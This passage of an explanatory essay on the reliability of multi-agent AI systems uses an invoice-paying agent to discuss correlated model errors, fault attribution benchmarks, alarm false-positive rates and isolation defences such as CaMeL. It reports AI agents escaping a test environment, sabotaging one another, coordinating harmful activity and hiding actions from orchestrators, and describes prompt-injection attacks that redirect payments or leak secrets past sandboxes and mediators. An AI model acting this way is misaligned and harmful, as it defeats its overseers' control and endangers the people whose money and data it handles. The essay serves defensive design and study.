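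The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model scored 71.8 per cent. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so models should make fewer shared errors on an invoice with a clear total. But people also found these items hard, and by the same measure human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent voters.

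Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent predicted from the pairwise correlations. Those were only 17 problems, and an error in an answer key would also make every model look wrong. Still, if every model gets a problem wrong, neither voting nor choosing among their answers can produce the right one.

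Shared weaknesses can also affect how agents behave. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites the 2026 Hugging Face hack, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. If agents run on near-identical models, one agent's willingness to go along with another is little evidence that the other is behaving well.

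### Mobileye's multiplication

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, relies heavily on independence between subsystems. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Each subsystem has to detect everything on the road, and the finished car contains both.

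Mobileye plans to test its two subsystems separately and multiply their error rates. *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars—but there's a problem* (Ars Technica, 2018) reports the company's argument that if each subsystem makes a sensing error less than once in 30,000 hours, both will do so together less than once in about a billion hours (30,000 × 30,000 is 900 million). This calculation treats each hour of driving as one trial.

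Testing subsystems separately would take far less driving than testing the whole system. Mobileye's co-founder Amnon Shashua estimated that whole-system testing would take a billion hours and 30 billion miles of driving, according to The Register's *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018). By the 3/n rule, a developer needs 90,000 hours without an error to be 95 per cent confident that a subsystem errs at most once in 30,000 hours. Directly showing a rate of one error in 900 million hours would take 2.7 billion hours, and a conventional design might need a new test after each software update.

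Critics mainly attack the premise that the two subsystems fail independently. Mobileye had acknowledged in its white paper on the plan that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argued that their mistakes would still differ, since a camera might miss an object in bad weather while lidar might detect one that isn't there. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that the failures would be as independent as Mobileye assumed, and said that someone would have to demonstrate that independence in practice. The analyst Sam Abuelsamid added that the software that combines the two subsystems can have faults of its own.

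The beta-factor model shows how much Mobileye's calculation depends on this premise. If 1 per cent of each subsystem's errors have a common cause (β = 0.01), the two fail together about once in three million hours, 300 times as often as Mobileye's calculation suggests. To keep the result near one in 900 million, β can't be much more than 1 in 30,000. Showing that by ordinary driving would require about 90,000 errors by one subsystem, none of which coincided with an error by the other. At one error per 30,000 hours, this would take 2.7 billion hours of driving, which is the testing the argument was supposed to avoid. Butler and Finelli likewise concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when the required reliability is extreme.

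Engineers can look for common causes more efficiently by driving in fog or staging situations that confuse cameras. Even with a β of 1 per cent, the car would make such errors one hundredth as often as either subsystem alone. Mobileye's design probably makes its cars safer, but multiplying the two subsystems' test results doesn't establish by how much. The chief executive of Waymo, a competitor, described cameras, lidar and radar as complementary and "not backups to each other", as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*.

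### Making the second checker different

The obvious remedy for the invoice firm is to run its two checkers on different models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the benefit with 15 open-weight models. They give an exact formula for the probability that two models accept the same false claim:

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

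Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues used two methods to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With the other method, that share rose slightly.

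These models made many errors, so the first term in the formula was large. Accurate checkers would gain more from diversity. If two checkers each miss 1 per cent and the same correlations hold, which the experiment didn't test, replacing one with a model from another family would reduce joint misses from 1 in 273 to 1 in 374. But if the replacement misses 2 per cent, the joint rate is 1 in 262, which is slightly worse than keeping both checkers in the same family, and the firm also has to pay a second supplier.

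Models from different companies may still behave alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Tieman and Markou recommend choosing models that produce text differently, and they estimate this difference by compressing the models' responses together. Groups of five chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups, a useful improvement that still leaves the models far from independent.

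Giving two checkers different evidence can help more than giving them different models. If both receive their fields from the same reader, a misread total reaches both, even if they run different models. The second checker could instead compare the invoice with the warehouse's record of what arrived. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...*, found support for this in small image-recognition experiments. Networks with separate training data and different architectures still had an error correlation near 0.60. Giving the networks different views of the same object, to simulate different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough to deliver the promised reduction in testing. Extra evidence also requires extra access. A second checker that opens the original invoice no longer depends on the reader, but instructions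 a supplier has hidden in the invoice can now reach it.

A conventional program doesn't share a language model's weaknesses. When it compares account numbers, a persuasive sentence can't change the result. But it can check only what someone can state exactly, and it still depends on the firm's records. If the orders list net prices, the program will approve the same wrong amount as the AI checker. If a coding agent writes the program, it may also contain some of the shared mistakes, as the circle error shows.

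A formal check goes further by proving that a property holds in every case a mathematical model covers. Mobileye uses such a model for its driving rules, which define safe distances and who is to blame for a crash. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies a version of these rules and gives testing the separate role of providing evidence that the formal model works as expected. Writing the model takes skill, and all the proofs depend on its assumptions.

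## Finding the subsystem at fault

Some wrong payments will get past a firm's checkers, however the firm arranges them. The argument's fourth premise is that an investigator can then trace the failure to the responsible subsystem. Engineers call this fault attribution. When a run has visibly failed, the best automated methods usually identify the right agent, but in long runs they miss the step where it went wrong more often than they find it. If a subsystem does something dangerous while doing its job well, there may be no failed run to investigate. The firm then depends on alarms, and most of them will be false if dangerous subsystems are rare.

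### Poor work and worrying behaviour

A subsystem's poor work shows up in the results. If a supplier complains that the firm has underpaid it, the investigator knows which run failed and what the right amount was. To find the cause, the investigator needs the run's trace, ideally with everything each subsystem received and returned. The complaint may come late because, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, an agent can fail without raising an error, and the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

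A subsystem can produce excellent results and still behave in worrying ways. Suppose the updater, which keeps the supplier records current, also asks for access to the payroll every night. The records are correct and the payments arrive, so the results don't reveal the problem. To detect it, the firm needs a record of what the updater tried to do, including the requests the system refused, and a clear statement of what its role requires. The surrounding software has to keep this record, because a subagent that hides something from its orchestrator can also leave it out of its own report. Tests that give the updater a chance to misbehave can add evidence, as long as it doesn't recognise them as tests.

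### The decisive error in a wrong payment

Most research on failed runs looks for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The correction leaves all earlier steps unchanged, though later steps may change in response. The responsible agent is the one that took the decisive step.

Sometimes this gives a clear answer. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which a program correctly calculated that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeated the mistake. Nothing before the misreading was wrong, and correcting the misreading would have fixed the answer.

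The invoice agent can also fail in a less clear-cut way. Suppose it pays only €3,400 on an invoice for €4,046, which is €3,400 plus €646 tax.

| Step | Subsystem | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks the reader for "the amount", without mentioning tax |
| 2 | Reader | Returns €3,400, the price before tax |
| 3 | Checker | Finds an order for "€3,400 plus tax", overlooks the last two words and answers "Match" |
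| 4 | Orchestrator | Sends €3,400 to the payer |
| 5 | Payer | Pays €3,400 |

Suppose first that a run succeeds if no wrong amount leaves the account. Correcting the reader would achieve this. Correcting the checker would too, because the orchestrator would then hold the invoice back. A clearer note at step 1 might also have worked. Say the investigator replays the run ten times with a clearer note, and the reader returns the full total in six of them. The orchestrator is at fault if six in ten is enough, but the reader is at fault if a correction has to work every time.

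Now suppose that a run succeeds only if the agent pays the right amount. Correcting only the reader no longer helps, because the checker would compare €4,046 with €3,400 and report a difference. Correcting only the checker also leaves the invoice unpaid. The run still fails if any one of the three mistakes is corrected alone, so by this standard it has no decisive error.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead places the decisive step at the point where a failure becomes inevitable. Under this rule, if a later subsystem is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, that later subsystem is at fault.

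Interface contracts can settle part of the dispute. The reader's contract required it to return the total including tax, so the reader broke the contract no matter how vague the note was. The checker presumably broke its own contract too. A firm that wants to prevent the next wrong payment may find a list of broken contracts more useful than a single subsystem to blame.

This difficulty predates language-model agents. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studied a system that captioned photographs. One learned part detected likely words in the picture, a second turned them into candidate sentences, and a third ranked the sentences. Each part's output depended on the quality of what it received, so the researchers couldn't tell from a bad caption which part needed work. They had crowd workers correct the output of individual parts, then ran the rest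 of the system to see whether the captions improved. Better output from one part could make the captions worse, since later parts may be tuned to compensate for an earlier part's mistakes. Similarly, a firm that repaired only its invoice reader would find that the checker now held back correct invoices.

### How often the right agent gets the blame

The usual starting point for measuring automated attribution is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Some runs come from automatically assembled teams, and the others come from a hand-designed team and have longer logs. In the original experiments, the best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right 14.2 per cent of the time.

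Both figures have risen since. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, correctly identified the agent 72.3 per cent of the time and the step 52.7 per cent. Recent frontier models do nearly as well without a special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked Claude Opus 5. It correctly identified the agent in 66.7 per cent of the shorter logs, which average nine steps, and the step in 50.8 per cent. For the longer logs, which average 29 steps, the figures were 82.1 and 35.7 per cent. These percentages imply that the test included only about 28 long logs, so each one counts for 3.6 percentage points.

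Who&When records what the agents produced but not what they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of its failures from outputs alone. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems. A small program between the agents and their models captured every request and response, and the record also includes the tool results and the system's design. Given the full record, an investigating agent named the right component 65.9 per cent of the time and the right step 30.3 per cent of the time. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to about 54 and 17 per cent, so the full record improved both, with a larger relative gain for the step.

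The investigating agent in these tests also had the correct answer to the task. When Chen and colleagues withheld it, accuracy fell to 59.1 and 26.1 per cent. A firm knows the right amount if its supplier has complained, but may not if it has only a vague suspicion. These results come from older models. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since trained a small model together with the software around it. On TraceElephant, it beat the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 14 points at naming the agent at fault.

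Human labels are expensive and uncertain, so Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) created failures on purpose in *Who&When Pro*. They replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserted one error and let the run continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the faulty step is known.

Inserted errors seem to be much easier to find than natural ones. Guo and colleagues tested one method on 1,228 runs from both benchmarks, divided into five groups. Averaged over the groups, it correctly identified the agent at fault 66.8 per cent of the time and the step at fault 57.6 per cent of the time. For a team design called Magentic-One, it found 80.9 per cent of the inserted errors but only 31.0 per cent of the decisive steps in natural failures. The natural runs may also differ in length, subtlety and the reliability of their labels, which could explain part of the gap. The lower figure is probably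 the better guide for firms, because their failures will be natural ones.

The way the runs were constructed also left evidence of which step had been inserted. In 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, the inserted step was the only one that differed from a progress log stored with the run. Guo and colleagues removed that log before testing, but a method with access to it could have found the inserted step in those runs by comparing each step with the log.

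Real agent runs can also be far longer than those in Who&When, which average 22 steps. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected 1,140 natural failures with an average of 156 steps. Their best method named the responsible role 51.1 per cent of the time and the step 24.1 per cent. For comparison, always naming the role most often at fault in each of the five data sources would have been right about the role 40.3 per cent of the time. They ran the full comparison with only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a stronger model might do better.

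| Benchmark | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, with DeFA | 184 natural | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant, with replay | 220 natural, full traces | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro text sample, with DeFA | 300 with an inserted error | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 natural, long | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The 85.4 per cent covers only the 89 runs in that sample where the benchmark scores the agent. DeFA was much worse at naming the kind of error. It chose correctly only 41.0 per cent of the time from the 17 kinds on the *Who&When Pro* dataset card, which include delegation errors and over-reliance on another agent.

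### When experts disagree

People also find it hard to identify the exact step. When two annotators independently labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same role 66.1 per cent of the time and the same step 40.3 per cent. In 38.1 per cent of the pairs, their steps were more than 20 apart. Zhang and colleagues resolved such disagreements by expert review, so the final labels are better than one person's opinion. However, a method that misses the labelled step may still have found a defensible one.

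*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is often no single right answer about which step caused a failure. Three experts each examined 289 logs and marked every step they considered a cause. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2 per cent were marked by all three and 56.1 per cent by only one. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an agent that starts by writing code. The paper concludes that language models appear bad at attribution only because earlier benchmarks accept a single answer.

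That conclusion goes somewhat too far. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, which leaves more room for disagreement than asking for the earliest decisive one. Models also ranked the suspects in the experts' order better than chance, though far from perfectly, especially on long logs. A ranked list is more useful to an engineer, who can examine the reader first and the checker second, than to a program that must decide by itself which subsystem to withdraw.

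Agreement is much higher on coarser questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* asks only whether a failed software task was the fault of the agent or of the task itself. Human annotators reached an agreement score (kappa) of 0.929, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The best automated judge, which could run code and tests, scored 0.833.

The fourth premise requires identifying only the subsystem at fault, which is the easier task. Repeated failures can also make the faulty subsystem easier to identify. Suppose a method is right two-thirds of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three subsystems. If the reader causes 30 failures, the method will attribute about 20 to the reader and about three to each of the others, so the reader stands out. But if the method tends to attribute errors to whichever subsystem they surface in, collecting more failures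 won't correct that bias.

### Reading, tracing and replaying a run

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole log and ask which step was decisive. Alternatively, the model can be shown the log one step at a time until it reports an error, or asked which half contains the error, repeating the question with that half. Deng and colleagues compared these methods on Who&When with the same model. It identified the agent at fault more often when given the whole log than when halving it (62.5 against 54.9 per cent), but identified the decisive step less often (17.9 against 31.5 per cent).

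When logs are very long, the model may also stop looking too soon. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 failures whose logs had a median length of 286,000 tokens. Prompting the model to keep looking for evidence it hadn't yet examined raised its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly named causes, from 0.471 to 0.608. Simply letting it continue raised the score only to 0.479.

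Other methods trace information between steps. DeFA first links each request in the log to its result, then links each step to the earlier ones whose information it uses. It marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements, follows the links from those steps back to their sources and forward to their effects, and uses a model to identify which correction would have made the run succeed.

In one of its examples, an agent had to count the films that appear in two top-ten lists. A web-browsing agent fetched a table at step 12, an assistant compared the lists at step 16, and the answer at step 19 was five instead of six. The table had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the assistant counted the film just below it instead. The links run from step 12 through step 16 to step 19. Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to step 16 because the table was right and the comparison was wrong.

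Knowing where information came from doesn't show whether an agent used it properly, so BLADE picks up to two likely sources for each step and audits whether the agent used them faithfully. Linking steps to sources gave mixed results on its own, but adding these audits raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points. The audits are much weaker evidence in natural failures. When an inserted error caused the failure, 59.5 per cent of the decisions flagged as possible new errors were the decisive step, compared with 9.8 per cent of unflagged decisions. In Who&When's natural failures, the figures were 11.9 and 5.2 per cent.

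All these methods estimate the effect of a correction without trying it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished log isn't enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely happened alongside it. They propose restoring the agent to an earlier state, changing only the suspected cause and letting it continue from there. In one experiment they cite, coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs, starting each time from either a clean copy of the program or the copy left by earlier repairs. They fixed 58.9 per cent of bugs with clean copies and 36.5 per cent with inherited ones, which is direct evidence that earlier work caused some of the later failures.

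Replay has so far added little to benchmark scores. On TraceElephant, it raised step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent and barely changed agent accuracy. A replay can also diverge from the original run without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then restored them and let a fixed program continue. Nine of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original when the tool failure rate was 5 per cent, and 20 diverged when it was 20 per cent. Five restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. The saved states lacked the current position in the random number sequence, and saving it too removed every divergence. The experiment involved no language model and the divergences never changed a final result, so how often they would mislead a real investigation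 is unknown.

*CARE* (2026) describes replays for customer-service agents in live use that vary the model, the instructions and the tools separately where feasible. This addresses the complaint that nobody can tell a bad prompt from a bad model. If the replays can't isolate the cause, the failure keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown", which prevents developers from retraining a model to work around a broken tool. The underpaid invoice should probably get the same label.

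Narrow subsystems are easier to replay. The investigator can send the recorded invoice and note to the reader 20 more times without involving the bank or any other agent. If the reader returns the price before tax 18 times, the firm has found a part to repair, whether or not its mistake counts as decisive. Replaying one subsystem alone won't reproduce a failure that arises only from an exchange between several agents, such as the sabotage among Anthropic's competing copies.

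### Ten false alarms for every real one

None of these methods can find the updater that requests payroll access, because they start from a failed run and search for the decisive error. The firm needs an alarm triggered by behaviour instead, such as a rule that counts refused requests, a classifier that checks messages between agents, or a monitor of a model's internal activity.

Suppose that 1 subagent in 1,000 is faulty in some dangerous way, and that an alarm catches 95 per cent of faulty subagents and goes off for 1 per cent of sound ones. Among 100,000 subagents, 100 are faulty and 99,900 are sound. The alarm goes off for 95 of the faulty ones and 999 of the sound ones, so only 95 of 1,094 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are true. In general, if r is the share of subagents that are faulty, d the share of those that the alarm catches and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are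 true is

rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

A perfect catch rate would raise the result only to 9.1 per cent. The false-alarm rate and the share of faulty subagents affect it much more.

| Faulty subagents | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 91% |

A program that quarantined a subagent after every alarm, isolating it while it was running, would stop about ten sound subagents for each faulty one. This can still be worthwhile. If stopping a sound invoice reader costs €50 in clerks' time, automatic quarantine saves money when a faulty reader would do more than about €525 of damage before a person could look into the alarm. Damage on that scale is plausible for a subagent that can move money or change account numbers, but less so for one that only drafts letters.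 The same alarm is far too weak to justify automatically deleting or retraining a subagent, since that would be a mistake about ten times out of eleven.

Requiring a second alarm helps, but shared causes of error limit the gain, as they do with a second checker. With the same rates for both alarms and independent false alarms, 90 per cent of double alarms would be true. If a tenth of each alarm's false alarms had a common cause, just under half of double alarms would be true.

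The firm can measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary work, provided nearly all its subagents are sound. If it has never found a real dangerous subagent, it has to measure the catch rate on subagents deliberately made faulty. As with inserted errors in failed runs, these may be easier to catch than those that arise naturally.

The calculation also assumes that faults in different subagents are independent. If 1,000 subagents run on the same model and the fault is in its weights, all of them may be faulty at once. About ten alarms would be normal for a sound model, but several hundred would suggest that the model itself is faulty. Quarantining subagents one by one would not fix that.

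## Isolation: limiting what a subsystem can reach

An alarm is useful only if the operator can act on it, so the argument's fifth premise is that an operator can isolate a faulty subsystem and then correct it while the rest keep working. Isolation works for AI agents, though tests disagree widely about how much it reduces the number of tasks they complete. It is less effective where agents have to share their work, and it doesn't undo anything a subsystem did before the operator cut it off.

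### Before and after an alarm

An operator can limit a subsystem before anything goes wrong. Under the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. A sandbox applies this principle to a subsystem's surroundings, for instance by giving the invoice reader one file and no network connection. Restrictions on information flow apply it to messages, for instance by letting the reader return only five fields.

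Quarantine limits a running subsystem that has come under suspicion. The operator stops it, cuts off its messages, or revokes its passwords and keys.

| What the operator limits | In advance | In quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The payer can pay only accounts in the supplier records | The operator revokes the payer's bank password |
| Surroundings | The reader runs in a sandbox with one file and no network | The operator freezes the sandbox and keeps it for the investigation |
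| Messages | The reader can return only five fields | The orchestrator stops accepting anything from the reader |

Both practices come from fault containment, which means building a computer so that a fault in one part doesn't spread to others. An operating system gives each running program its own region of memory, and the processor blocks attempts to write outside it, so a crash in a text editor leaves the payroll program intact. Fault-tolerant computers went further by taking the faulty part out of service. Tandem Computers' machines, sold from the late 1970s, had several processors, each with its own memory, that communicated only by messages. A processor that detected an error in itself stopped at once, and another took over its work.

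AI agents fit this tradition imperfectly. A crashed program usually stops producing output, whereas a faulty invoice reader keeps returning plausible amounts. A capable agent that meets an obstacle may also look for a way around it, which an ordinary faulty program doesn't do. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into another company's systems (TechTarget, *When AI agents go rogue*, 2026).

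Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but agents now have far more access. In spring 2025, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but a year later such access was routine. Limits set in advance reduce the possible damage even if nobody notices the fault, which is a large advantage when most alarms are false.

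### One model plans and another reads

The invoice reader's most obvious danger is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read. A sandbox doesn't fully prevent the harm. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an injected instruction can still make a sandboxed agent send confidential data in an ordinary-looking message if the agent is allowed to send email.

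CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, restricts the flow of information inside the agent. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's mechanism. Suppose a clerk asks a CaMeL version of the invoice agent to pay an invoice if it matches the firm's order.

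1. A planning model reads the clerk's request, but not the invoice. It writes a short program: open the invoice, extract the fields, look up the order, compare the two, and pay if they match.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs this plan. Only the interpreter can call tools such as the bank connection.
3. When the plan needs the fields, the interpreter gives the invoice to a reading model that has no tools. This model returns an amount, an account number and the other values in a fixed format.
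4. The interpreter stores each value with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, the values and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call.

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the supplier list to a stranger, it never reaches the planning model, so the plan has no email step and no email is sent. But a hidden instruction could instead cause the reading model to return a thief's account number. The plan's steps would stay the same but one of its values would be false, so CaMeL needs the tags as well as the two models.

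One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample rules forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. The invoice agent could never pay anything under this rule, because both values come from the invoice, which is untrusted. The designer could change the plan to take the account number from the supplier records and the amount from the order, but a strict interpreter would still block the payment, because the invoice determined which supplier and order to look up.

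So the designer has to write exceptions. For example, the system could trust any account listed in the supplier records and any amount that matches the one agreed in the order, regardless of which invoice led to them. If nobody has tampered with the records, the worst a forged invoice could then do is trigger payment of a real order to its real supplier, perhaps too early or twice.

### What the separation costs

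Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools for tasks such as banking and travel booking. It measures how many ordinary tasks an agent completes and how many injected attacks succeed. In the original evaluation, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026). *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes this performance as comparable.

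Two later papers found much lower task success. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on all 97 ordinary tasks in the benchmark. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran it on the banking tasks with two models and cites a comparison on tasks in Slack.

| Tasks | Success with CaMeL's policies on | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, original evaluation | 77% | 84% with no defence |
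| AgentDojo, 97 tasks | 30% | 61% with SecureClaw, a rival defence |
| Banking, 16 tasks run three times | 37.5% | 67–71% with CaMeL's policies off |
| Slack, 21 tasks | 33% | 38% with TypeGuard, a rival defence, or 71% with TypeGuard's policies off |

These tests used different models and conditions, and the SecureClaw evaluation had to run CaMeL through an adapter. The banking figures have margins of error above 20 percentage points. Still, strict policies roughly halved task success in both the banking and Slack tests. According to the TypeGuard paper, many of the tasks require information flows that no secure policy would allow.

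Garby and colleagues also separated what the two-model design achieves from what the policies add. In 97 of their 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack requires a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would never include. For example, a plan to summarise recent transactions has no payment step. In the other 47, a normal plan already contains everything the attack requires.

Five of the 622 attack runs that finished succeeded with CaMeL's policies off, and none of 588 did with them on. That difference alone seems too small to justify the policies, but they could help more against a thief who had studied the firm's agent and could write better attacks than AgentDojo's, which are fixed in advance. A policy can still refuse a payment when an attack has fooled the model.

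Two of the five successes involved a task in which the user told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool those instructions might require. This gave control back to whoever wrote the file, even though the planning model never read it.

Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, lets the planning model write exceptions into the plan before the agent reads any outside data. With its checks always on, it completed 65 to 75 per cent of the banking tasks, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. The invoice agent's routine work is similar, since it also makes payments based on outside documents. Removing the exceptions blocks this attack, but for one model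 it also reduced task success from 75 to 62.5 per cent. A tag can record that a bill came from outside the firm, but not whether the firm owes the money, so the agent still has to check the order.

Tracking the origin of values is also easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL tags a variable when a step that depends on a secret changes it, but not when the program skips that step. An unchanged variable can therefore reveal the secret. They wrote Randori's interpreter in Lean and proved that it prevents such leaks, except that secret data may affect whether a program finishes.

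Other systems from 2026 extend CaMeL or replace parts of it. CaMeL checks one tool call at a time against its policies, so a plan that lacks a required approval may run for an hour before the interpreter refuses its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the whole plan into a finite set of states and check every path through it before any tool runs. For the invoice agent, such a check could reject a plan in which the payer might act before the checker has answered. When a check fails, their system gives the planning model the failing path so that the model can repair the plan. Because the translation simplifies loops, the check may reject some safe plans.

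Planning in advance is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because each click depends on what has just appeared. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planning model write branches for the situations it could foresee. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks, and agents using them kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add a step, but could influence which branch the agent took. For example, a fake cookie notice could lead the agent to a malicious website through a branch written for real cookie notices.

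Two further results suggest that security restrictions don't always reduce task success by the same amount. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) enforces its rules through a programming language's types, without separating the planner from the reader. Its task success was comparable to CaMeL's, and the only attack counted as successful was a hotel review that the agent was allowed to quote. *Environment Steering* (2026) reports that its data-flow policies raised average task success on AgentDojo by 12.7 per cent while cutting attack success by 23.7 per cent. With one model, the policies stopped every attack but also blocked some safe actions.

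### A thousand agents and one database

The invoice agent's subsystems exchange only a few fields. In Anthropic's November 2026 run, which repeated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents had to share much more. Martin and colleagues describe a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that finished in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in a sandbox on its own small virtual machine, with no internet access. Anthropic used separate machines partly because, when 100 agents shared one, more than half of the runs exhausted its memory, disk space or processing power and had to be stopped or restarted.

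Each sandbox could connect only to a gateway, a program that forwarded requests to three places: the Claude model that powered the agent, a shared repository of proof files, and a shared database where the agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

This design keeps an agent from accessing the internet or another agent's machine. But a misleading note in the database can affect every agent that reads it, however well the sandboxes work. In Anthropic's server-rewriting experiment, separate virtual machines didn't stop the three copies from sabotaging one another through the machine they shared.

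In the Fermat run, the repository was better protected than the database. Each agent had its own branch of the repository and had to submit its work to the main branch, where a grader checked the proofs. A bad note in the database could waste time but couldn't make a false proof pass the grader. When agents share a store, their isolation therefore depends heavily on how well someone can check what enters it.

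A firm can't formally verify a note such as "this supplier's prices now exclude tax", but it can let each agent write only in its own part of the database, record the author of every entry, and use fixed fields where possible. A false entry can still mislead a reader, but an operator can hide all of an agent's entries at once if that agent comes under suspicion.

### Closing one route leaves others open

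Yang and colleagues conclude in their September 2026 review of security in multi-agent systems that blocking one step of an attack doesn't protect the whole system if another route leads to the same harm. For example, if a firm stops its reader from contacting the internet, confidential data can still leave through the payer's message to the bank.

Singh and Srinivasa tested a coding agent that had to upload a status report. When its sandbox had no network connection, they observed no harm from attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of 32 ordinary runs. They then added a mediator, a program outside the sandbox that sends approved requests on the agent's behalf. Legitimate uploads worked again, but the mediator checked only the destination, so when an injected instruction added a secret to the report, the mediator delivered the secret too.

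A check for known lines of secret text stopped some of these attacks, but others got through by sending the secret in a slightly different form. Singh and Srinivasa then allowed only the exact report the agent was supposed to publish. This blocked both test attacks, but it also rejected two harmless reports with different formatting. When they made the check ignore formatting, the harmless reports passed and the attacks still failed. That last trial had only four runs, and all the studies used a single model, so they don't show how often such defences work. They do show that a system that limits where messages can go also needs to limit what they contain.

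### After forty invoices

Yang and colleagues also found that stopping a subsystem prevents new harm from it but does not restore the rest of the system, because the subsystem's earlier output may already be in memory, in files, or in the instructions of other agents.

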